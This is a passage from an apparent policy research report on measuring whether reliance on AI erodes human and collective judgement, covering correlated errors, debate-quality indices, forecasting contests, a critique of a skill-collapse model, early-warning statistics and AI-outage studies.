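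Some standard methods compare teams that get the assistant later with teams that already have it. If the early teams' contributions are still falling, this comparison understates the effect on later teams. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each team only with teams that do not yet have the assistant.

Even a well-run study of this kind could not show whether a society was close to collapse. The threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward, while the study would measure how contributions respond to AI accuracy. To convert one into the other, researchers would need to know how much the AI reduces the reward for effort, and whether contributions fell because people learned less or because they shared less of what they learned. Kallel and El Louadi tentatively suggest comparing professions whose licensing rules change the balance between private learning and public sharing.

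A study lasting a year or two would also miss slower changes. Contributions might fall at first and recover once employers began rewarding them, or people might keep contributing out of habit and gradually stop.

Another limitation is that all the teams read the same public sources. If teams with AI stop contributing, those sources get worse for teams without it too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal this shared loss. The study could therefore measure how AI directly discourages effort, but it would miss the feedback that turns a decline into a collapse. To observe that feedback, researchers would need to spend years following communities that share little knowledge with one another, such as programming forums in different languages.

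## Measuring deliberation and independent judgement

People who read the same sources, or ask the same AI, tend to make the same mistakes. A group can therefore lose decision-making capacity even if none of its members becomes less skilled. Suppose a ministry asks 100 people to estimate the cost of a railway and averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, the high guesses roughly cancel the low ones. But if they all consulted an AI that overlooked the price of land, most of them will guess too low, and averaging won't remove that error.

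### The effective number of judges

The correlation of people's errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n people are equally accurate, their average is as good as that of a smaller number of fully independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table shows this for 100 people who each typically miss by 10%.

| Correlation r | Effective number of judges | Typical error of the average |
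|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1% |

Adding people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At r = 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, even for a group of a million people.

A group's average estimate can become less accurate even if every member's own estimate improves. If AI advice cuts each person's typical error from 10% to 7% but raises the correlation between their errors, r, from 0.1 to 0.3, the error of the average rises from 3.3% to 3.9%. Tests of individuals would show an improvement, and a count of decisive coalitions would not change.

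To estimate r, researchers need questions with known answers to check whether people err in the same direction on the same questions. When the right answer is unknown, researchers usually measure how similar people's answers are. This substitute is imperfect because answers also become more alike when everyone gets closer to the truth.

### Does AI make people's answers more alike?

Most experiments on this have used creative tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people thought up gifts, toys and new uses for household objects. Judges rated the ideas from people who used ChatGPT as more creative. But in the toy task, the most extreme case, only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unlike any other idea in the set, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it. These percentages depend on how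 similar two ideas have to be to count as overlapping.

The difference is smaller for essays. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as each GPT-4 essay. These studies compared essays written by people with essays written entirely by AI, so the results apply more to people who delegate the whole essay than to those who ask for suggestions.

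The effect seems to grow with adoption. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), people who worked with an AI agent produced better work with less effort, but the work became less varied across the population as more people adopted the same agent. The paper also cites research in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to the AI. A withdrawal test that scored each person separately would not detect this loss of variety.

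Using different AI products may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to the same open-ended requests, then looked at groups of the 50 most similar answers. On average, each group included answers from about eight models, whereas it would have come from just one if every model had its own distinctive ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) likewise concludes that spreading users across providers does not restore the lost variety.

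*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much but not all of the measured similarity to this overlap in topic. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

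Their criticism applies less to the toy and essay studies, which compared AI with people doing the same task. It seems fairly well established that AI can make people's work more alike, but much less clear that this is happening across society. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real GPT use that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out, but also periods when diversity rose.

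A narrower range of toys would not by itself harm anyone's decisions, but the deference that Herdagdelen and colleagues found among policy analysts could, because analysts who follow the same agent will share its errors. Nobody has yet measured how much AI raises r in real decisions by courts, ministries or hospitals.

### One global AI or many local ones

AI systems also learn from what people write, so people's shared errors can return to them as advice. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Two of its four authors also worked on the knowledge-collapse model, but this paper focuses on whose evidence counts.

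Everyone starts with one honest but imprecise piece of evidence about some fact. In each later round, people combine their contacts' beliefs with the AI's answer:

new belief = (1 − β) × contacts' average belief + β × AI's answer

Here β is how heavily a person relies on the AI. The AI's answer is also an average:

new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

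The weights represent how much each group contributes to the training data, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the best possible one would be the simple average of all the original evidence.

People can miss this target even without AI. Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to a majority group, and any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority's evidence should get 67% of the weight in the final consensus, but it gets 76% because majority members have more contacts to influence.

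Now add an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. Putting these numbers into the model's formula gives the majority's weight in the consensus:

| | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups rely on AI equally (β = 0.3) | 68% | 71% |
| Minority relies on it far more (β = 0.9, majority 0.05) | 72% | 80% |

In three of the four cases, the AI brings the consensus closer to the ideal 67% than people get without it. It does harm when it updates quickly and the minority relies on it heavily. Minority members then mostly stop listening to one another and adopt an answer that already reflects the majority's influence.

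Developers could adjust the training weights to suit a society if they knew exactly how it was connected, but in practice they don't. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of weights would improve the consensus across a wide range of societies. They prove that a range of weights does if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but that essentially none does if it updates faster. Giving the minority extra weight is also unreliable. When both groups rely on the AI equally and lightly, it helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high ones.

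The model also compares one global AI with several local ones. Each of two groups has first-hand evidence about a different topic. For example, a farming region might know about soil and a port about shipping. A local AI learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local AIs improve the consensus on both topics compared with no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic, because the same training weights cannot favour the farmers on soil and the port on shipping.

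The local AIs have an advantage by assumption, because the model gives each one the right experts to learn from. In real life, somebody would have to identify those experts, and people often disagree about who they are. People in the model also receive no new evidence after the start, so they cannot discover from experience that the AI is wrong. The result is a reason to measure three things: how far people's AI use is concentrated in a few AI models, how quickly developers retrain those models on text that AI has already influenced, and whose writing they train on. A regulator could ask every major AI model the same questions, with known answers, and calculate the correlation of their errors, since counting providers would not show whether their models make the same mistakes.

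### Scoring the quality of a debate

Besides judging independently, people who deliberate have to exchange reasons and be willing to change their minds. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) scores how well they do this in a recorded debate. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Coders read a transcript speech by speech and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be decided.

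| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: refers to the interests of particular groups | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: makes only negative remarks | 2: makes at least one positive remark |
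| Respect for others' demands | 0: makes only negative remarks | 2: makes at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

A reason is complete if the speaker explains how the proposal would lead to the result. In a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons, one member argued for taxing husbands and wives separately because it would give abused women the courage to leave home. The argument counted as one complete reason and scored 2 for justification.

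Two of the index's designers independently coded the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements. That figure overstates the index's reliability, because 168 of the judgements were in categories where every speech got the same score. They agreed on about 87% of the rest, and on only 73% of those about the level of justification. Coders who had not designed the index would probably agree less often.

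Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook* that high agreement between coders also would not show that the index measures good deliberation. Coders do not judge whether an argument is true, so a speaker can get full marks for two complete but false reasons. They don't judge sincerity either, because they cannot observe what a speaker thinks. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list both among the index's blind spots.

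These omissions matter more when AI writes the speeches. A politician could ask a chatbot for a speech with two complete reasons, an appeal to the common good and a positive remark about the people the policy is meant to help. That speech would score 6 out of 6 on the short version of the index, which combines justification, the common good and respect for groups. The speeches in the 1998 debate averaged about 4. A parliament's score could therefore rise while its members did less of the thinking. Politicians used speechwriters long before AI, but a person still had to work out the argument.

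Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring prepared speeches separately from replies to unexpected questions, since the DQI already treats each interruption as a speech of its own. If scores for prepared speeches rose while those for spontaneous replies fell, members would probably be relying more on help. Researchers could also ask members privately for their views before and after a debate to see whether anyone had changed their mind.

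### V-Dem's expert ratings

Coding debates by hand is slow. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, covers many more countries by asking experts to rate them. QoG's *Deliberative component index*, an entry in a database of government statistics, lists the five ratings that V-Dem combines into its deliberative component index: whether political elites give reasons for their policies, whether they appeal to the common good, whether they respect counterarguments, how widely they consult, and how much wider society takes part in the discussion.

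V-Dem has data for 182 countries from 1900 to 2025 (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026). It seeks at least five experts to rate each indicator in each country. The edition covering 2025 came out in March 2026, so a change in January 2025 would have taken 14 months to appear. That is faster than PISA, but the ratings are better suited to detecting a new government that stops consulting anyone than a gradual loss of judgement among officials.

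V-Dem also publishes a deliberative democracy index, which is easy to confuse with the component. It combines the component, H, with a score for electoral democracy, P:

index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

If H stays at 0.8 while P falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the index falls from 0.75 to 0.57, although deliberation has not changed. Studies of AI's effect on deliberation should therefore use the deliberative component, H, rather than the index.

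The experts would also struggle to recognise AI's influence. They can see that a minister gave reasons, but not whether the minister understood them. If AI had written most of the 50,000 submissions a government received on a new law, public participation might look unusually healthy. An agency could test this by phoning a random sample of submitters and asking them to explain their main point.

Experts may come to rely on AI too. V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the facts behind them. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose giving the experts AI-written background information with references, which the experts would then verify. This would make the ratings easier to check. But if all five experts read the same summary and the correlation of their errors rose to 0.5, they would provide only as much information as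 1.7 independent experts. Their closer agreement would also make the score look more certain. V-Dem could measure the summary's effect on agreement by giving it to a random half of its experts.

### When AI helps groups agree

AI can also improve deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 study with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups first wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted support overall. The AI then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms.

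Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterwards. The successful statements took account of dissenting views instead of just repeating the majority's. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study does not show that AI is better than trained mediators.

This result is compatible with the evidence that AI makes people's answers more alike. The participants wrote down their opinions before the AI was used, so the AI combined judgements they had formed independently. An AI that advises everyone before they form their opinions could remove that independence. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a review with a similar conclusion, that language models can reduce or increase a group's diversity depending on how people use them.

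Agreement alone is a poor measure of success, though, because a group can agree on something false. A mediator also decides which compromises people get to consider, which gives it some of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning similar groups to mediators built on different models. If groups with different mediators consistently reached different agreements, the mediators would be shaping the outcome. Researchers could also ask the same groups to settle a new question without AI some months later, to see whether they had become better or worse at reaching agreement.

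### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid a weakness of the DQI and V-Dem by using questions that eventually have right answers. Entrants estimate the probability of events, such as a company filing to sell shares by a certain date, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

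| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In spring, nine of the ten had done so, according to Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for a different contest, where the humans are superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

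The bots almost certainly caught up because AI improved. But the scores are relative, so they cannot show whether the professionals stayed as good as before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasters can only be compared with one another, because even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy. To track human judgement over the years, organisers would need a fixed baseline, such as a simple statistical rule that forecasts from how often similar events happened in the past.

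The contests also provide some evidence about shared errors. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but much larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The larger teams probably did worse mainly because they included weaker bots, but many bots also use the same few language models and news services, which limits how much pooling their forecasts helps. The maker of one successful bot deliberately included a model whose forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

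### Why the human baseline needs rules on AI

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots could not copy them. A test of human judgement also needs to keep the professionals from consulting AI. If they do, the contest compares AI with people who are using AI, and a tie gives little evidence of what those people could do alone. Their scores might even rise while their own skill declined.

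Banning chatbots would not be enough to keep AI from influencing the unaided group, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and betting markets and public forecasts already reflect predictions made by bots. Organisers would have to give the group a fixed collection of news articles and data, or record what its members read. Paying people for accuracy makes such rules harder to enforce, because it also gives them a reason to cheat.

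It would be more informative to assign forecasters at random to work alone, to work with AI throughout, or to record their own forecast before consulting AI. Organisers could then compare each group's average forecast with its members' individual forecasts. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The results might look like this:

| | Average member's score | Score of the group's average forecast |
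|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| With AI | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In this hypothetical example, AI makes the average member more accurate but the group slightly less accurate. Pooling the forecasts improves the score by 0.06 without AI but by only 0.01 with it, because AI makes the members' forecasts so alike. No contest organisers seem to have published this comparison, although they would need only the forecasts they already collect and a rule about who may use AI.

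Forecasting covers only part of collective judgement. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which events generally happened about as often as forecast. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Contests also favour questions that resolve within months, while governments often have to judge what would happen over decades, or which outcome they should want. And the professionals are a small, carefully chosen group who might keep their skill while everyone else's declined. A government could test its own judgement by running the same experiment with its officials, using questions about the policies they work on.

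## Models of sudden loss and statistical warning signals

The measures described so far would give people time to respond if capacity declined gradually. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) argues that the loss could instead be sudden. In the paper's model, human skill holds up well as AI improves, then collapses after one more small improvement. If this is right, governments would need a warning that comes before skill visibly falls.

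### How the model works

The model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), they learn more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H), and they learn faster if they already have some skill (H). The parameter e, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. The second term represents forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more.

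If delegation stays fixed, capability settles where learning balances forgetting. Without e, both terms contain H, so it cancels:

a(1 − H)(1 − D) = bD

H = 1 − (b/a) × D/(1 − D)

Park and colleagues fitted their model to PISA mathematics scores and got a learning rate a of 0.013 and a forgetting rate b of 0.004. With these values, capability settles at 0.92 if people delegate 20% of tasks, 0.69 at 50% and 0.28 at 70%. Above about 76%, forgetting outpaces learning and capability falls nearly to zero.

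This is an accelerating decline, but it has no cliff. The cliff comes from a second equation, in which people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate:

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [c(K − H) + gD]

Here c is how strongly people respond to the gap and g is the strength of social pressure. As people lose skill, the AI's advantage grows, so they delegate more and practise less. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues has a similar feedback, but it concerns shared knowledge rather than individual skill.

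### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

For any K below 1, the two equations have two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the starting point determines which one a society reaches. The skilled outcome becomes unstable only when K reaches 1, so the equations alone do not produce a threshold at 0.85.

Park and colleagues found the lower threshold by simulating 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation in each person's skill and delegation. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, at 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the threshold where the fall was steepest.

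The simulation assumed a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03, about four and seven times the values fitted to PISA, respectively. Park and colleagues note that slower forgetting, as in the PISA fit, raises the threshold. The simulation also has a "scope" setting, the share of cognitive work that AI can do, which appears in neither printed equation.

The starting point may matter too. The simulated people began with a capability of 0.8 and delegated 10% of tasks. In a version without random variation, a society that began at 0.95 and delegated 2% kept nearly all its capability for every K below 1. Park and colleagues varied five settings, but not starting capability, and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.93.

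They also describe the collapse as practically irreversible, estimating that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of full capability. Solving their equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Even this recovery is slow largely because they assume that people need skill to learn. Children start with no arithmetic and learn it within a few years because adults teach them, so recovery depends most on whether a society still has teachers and good records.

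### Testing the evidence

The model uses a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long reliance on autopilot. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of capability. But a failure rate measures how many people score below a pass mark, not how much their skill has declined. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and pilots' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average score drops from 95 to 78, the failure rate rises from 2% to 38%, but the average score has fallen by only 18%.

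Two other figures have similar problems. Park and colleagues convert a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30% decline, but a correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how large the change is. They also treat the 17% lower exam scores in Bastani and colleagues' study as forgetting, although the students may never have learned the material.

From each decline, Park and colleagues calculate a forgetting rate:

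b = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21% of its earlier level in about 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 per week. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the formula always fits perfectly when there is one observation and one unknown. The fit is therefore no evidence for the model. If the doctors kept forgetting at this rate, their unaided detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% within a year. The Japanese study of 53 endoscopists found no comparable fall over three years, and ordinary learning could hardly have hidden so large a loss.

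The model's main test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with the share of people online as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But people can use the internet without delegating mathematics to it. In 2022, 97% of Swedes were online. If they had also delegated 97% of their mathematics, the model would predict that Sweden would eventually lose nearly all its mathematical ability.

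The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation in PISA scores comes from lasting differences between countries such as Indonesia and Finland. Park and colleagues don't explain how they set each country's starting level. They compare their model to simpler ones using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every adjustable number, so lower is better. Their model scores 521 with three adjustable numbers. Separate straight lines for each country score 541, and exponential curves score 547 with 16 adjustable numbers, 15 of which set the countries' levels. If their model also needs 15 starting levels, counting them would raise its score to about 590, the worst of the three.

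Even a better fit would not support the threshold of 0.85, because this test uses only the first equation, which does not include AI capability, K.

### What PISA 2025 adds

The PISA 2025 results are a useful check because Park and colleagues did not fit their model to them. The model's rates appear to be yearly. If so, even students who delegated everything would lose only 0.4% of their capability a year, or at most about 6 points in three years from the 2022 average of 472. The average fell 9 points. For 2018 to 2022, the limit would be about 8 points, but OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports a record drop of 15. Link error could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Either other causes contributed to these drops or skill declines faster than the model allows.

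The trends in individual countries are mixed. Between 2015 and 2025, mathematics scores fell by 45 points a decade in Finland and 33 in Sweden, and rose by 35 in Türkiye, according to the OECD. These three trends fit the paper's pattern of decline where internet use was high early on and gains where it was low. But Korea and Japan, where nearly everyone is online, had no significant change. Scores in Indonesia, which the paper lists among the low-adoption countries with modest gains, fell by 24 points a decade.

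### Benchmark scores as AI capability

To place real AI models on the K scale, Park and colleagues divide each model's benchmark score by that of human experts, cap the result at 1 and average it over four tests, which cover general knowledge, short programming problems, and the American medical licensing and bar exams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4, from March 2023, averages 0.86. A less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam performance lowers its average to 0.83, which moves it from above the threshold to below it.

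Passing the bar exam is also much easier to measure than doing a lawyer's job, and a model could pass the exam long before it could do the job. A deeper problem is that the second equation subtracts human capability from K as if both were on the same scale. Nobody has shown that 0.86 on these four tests corresponds to 0.86 of full human capability.

Taken literally, the figures imply that the world crossed the 0.85 threshold years ago, since GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. The absence of an obvious collapse since then doesn't refute the model, because the simulation's steps have no stated length and so can't be used to date a collapse. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, which is fair, because the feedback between lost practice and further delegation is plausible but no evidence yet shows that it produces a sudden collapse at that level or any other.

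### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Park and colleagues suggest watching for statistical signs that a threshold is near. The best-known source for this idea is *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), which argues that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate may show similar warning signs before they tip. These signs come from critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point.

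Researchers rarely observe these recoveries directly, so they usually look for two side effects. When disturbances last longer, they overlap and add up, so measurements vary more widely (rising variance) and each measurement is more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation).

In the capability model with fixed delegation, a small gap between capability and its steady level closes at this rate:

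recovery rate = a(1 − D)H

| Delegation D | Steady capability H | Recovery rate | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.0096 | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.0045 | 154 years |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.0011 | 630 years |

Recovery is about nine times slower at 70% delegation than at 20%. The recovery times are hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt that the PISA fit measures how people learn and forget.

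Surveys held every few years could not detect this slowing. At the fitted rates, 97% of a disturbance would remain after three years at 20% delegation and 99.7% at 70%, a difference small enough to be hidden by sampling error. If real skills recover within weeks, surveys would also miss the slowing, because the disturbance would be gone long before the next test. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* stresses that measurements must be frequent enough to follow the recovery from small disturbances. PISA, for example, has produced only eight comparable mathematics averages since 2003.

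The method has worked where measurements were frequent. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* found signals in monthly case counts several years before the resurgence.

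Statistical warning signals have worked less well when conditions changed quickly. Most indicators failed to rise reliably before Europe's second wave of COVID-19, according to *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. Simulations suggested that the epidemic had too little time to settle after the first wave before people's behaviour changed again. The signals may fail for the same reason in workplaces that receive a more capable AI model every few months.

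These signals could also be absent before the collapse that the simulation predicts. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold of 0.85 to random variation, which pushes people into dependence earlier than the equations alone would. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that transitions caused purely by chance may be impossible to detect in advance.

If AI capability (K) did approach 1 gradually, recovery would slow first in delegation. Near the skilled outcome, people return to their old habits after a temporary rise in AI use at a rate of c(1 − K), which is five times slower when K is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. Daily usage records might show this slowing. Loss of skill would be much easier to detect with an ordinary test taken without AI than through a change in recovery speed, because by the time recovery is nine times slower in the table, human capability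 has already fallen from 0.92 to 0.28.

### AI outages as natural experiments

Measuring recovery requires a disturbance and frequent tests afterwards. An agency could have staff work without AI for two weeks, as in a long restoration drill, and then test their unaided skill every week to see how fast any improvement fades. Near a tipping point the improvement would fade more slowly, which the agency could easily mistake for good retention.

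Outages create disturbances that researchers don't have to arrange. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services. Wu studied how outages affect work using Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. Wu compared days with outages at Anthropic or OpenAI to other days, controlling for the month and the day of the week.

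| Days after an eight-hour outage | Accounts releasing new trading programs, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 (could be chance) |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.23 (could be chance) |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. Programs already in use kept trading as usual, so the outages seem to have interrupted only the writing of software. This is good evidence that some developers depend on AI, but weak evidence that they have lost skill, because someone who expects the service to return by evening may sensibly wait even if they could do the work alone.

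Repeated outages could still show a trend in dependence. If the same eight-hour outage caused a larger drop each year, or a longer delay before work returned to normal, dependence would probably be growing. Wu found no significant difference between the drops in 2025 and 2026, but the estimates are imprecise. The drop on the day of an outage could be anywhere from 8% to 51%.

A longer interruption should reveal more, because people cannot just wait for it to end. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban. A revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced it a year later and compared over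 36,000 users in Italy and other European countries. It found that less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks.

The two versions studied the same ban and reached very different conclusions, so a government should be wary of what it infers from a single outage. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research on the ban that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Output on GitHub is also an indirect measure of skill. A programmer might write less code during a ban because debugging takes longer, or more because they no longer discuss each change with a chatbot.

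*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain such figures. It describes a diary study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days. Participants postponed or dropped tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and often underestimated how long work would take. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". But some participants understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and two found asking other people more helpful than asking AI.

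Oh and colleagues caution against interpreting the disruption as lost skill, because people had organised their work around having AI. A student who leaves an email unpolished may still be able to polish it. Four days is too short to show whether people would adapt. A longer study could measure speed and quality daily, and repeat the withdrawal a year later with the same people and similar tasks. If they took longer to regain their normal pace the second time, they would probably have become more dependent. Separate unaided tests could show how much of the change was due to lost skill.

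### How often would an alarm be right?

Statistical warning signals produce many false alarms even with frequent data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how many by simulating two models fitted to each of three datasets, one of a stable system and one of a system heading for collapse. They ran each model 500 times and checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two.

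With false alarms allowed in 5% of stable systems, rising variance caught 25% of collapses in a simulated population, 5.0% in a laboratory population of water fleas and 5.4% in a record of ancient glaciation. The last two results are no better than chance. Catching 90% of collapses meant accepting false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable systems, respectively. A method that directly compared two fitted models did much better, and made no errors on the glaciation record. But that record had 121 data points. The method could also use it fully only because the models described the right kind of tipping point, and nobody knows which kind, if any, applies to human skill.

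Studies of past collapses can make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse only by chance and selected those that did. The selected systems showed warning signals unusually often, although nothing had been pushing them towards a tipping point. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019), Jäger and Füllsack identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. A false signal could arise in an occupation if scores became more variable just because some staff had adopted AI and others had not.

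The rarity of real collapses makes the problem worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 occupations (5%) are approaching a sudden loss of skill, and that a test detects 80% of these but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones:

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

An alarm would raise the estimated risk from 5% to 30%, which is useful, but most alarms would still be false. Without an alarm, the estimated risk would fall to about 1%.

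These error rates are optimistic. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports detection rates of up to 65%, with about 10% false alarms, from combining several indicators, including changes in the animals' traits. A more sensitive setting gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with false alarms more than half the time. The table applies several of the measured rates to the same 1,000 occupations.

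| Source of the error rates | Detection | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Combined indicators, population experiment | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Rising variance, simulated population | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| Rising variance, glaciation record | 5.4% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, an alarm leaves the estimated risk almost exactly where it started.

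False alarms also accumulate. If the hypothetical test ran every year and its errors were independent between years, about 65% of healthy occupations would have at least one false alarm within ten years. *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* warns of "detection fatigue" among users of a similar system for detecting disease outbreaks, which gave many false alarms before a rare mumps outbreak.

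A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and an alarm required failing both tests, 32 correct alarms and fewer than ten false ones would remain, so about 77% of alarms would be correct. Variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same scores would not have unrelated errors, because one unusual year could affect both. A direct test of what people can do without AI would come much closer to meeting this condition.

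## Turning indicators into a monitoring system for governments

A government that wanted warning of lost decision-making capacity would need several kinds of measurement, because tests of individual skill would not detect that a ministry had lost its records, and payroll counts would not reveal whether reviewers still read what they approve. Some measurements need only records that agencies already keep, while others need new surveys or data from AI companies.

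### Comparing the measures

In this table, a measure's lead time is how long before a serious failure of human judgement it would probably start to change. The lead times are rough guesses based on how each measure works, because nobody has yet observed such a failure across a whole society.

| Measure | What it shows | Lead time | Frequency | Cost | Who holds the data | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
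| AI usage records | How much people delegate | Years | Daily | Low | AI companies | Easy: the company chooses the categories |
| Override rates and review time | Whether reviewers have time to check, and how often they disagree | Months to years | Daily | Low | Employers | Easy: reviewers can reject cases at random |
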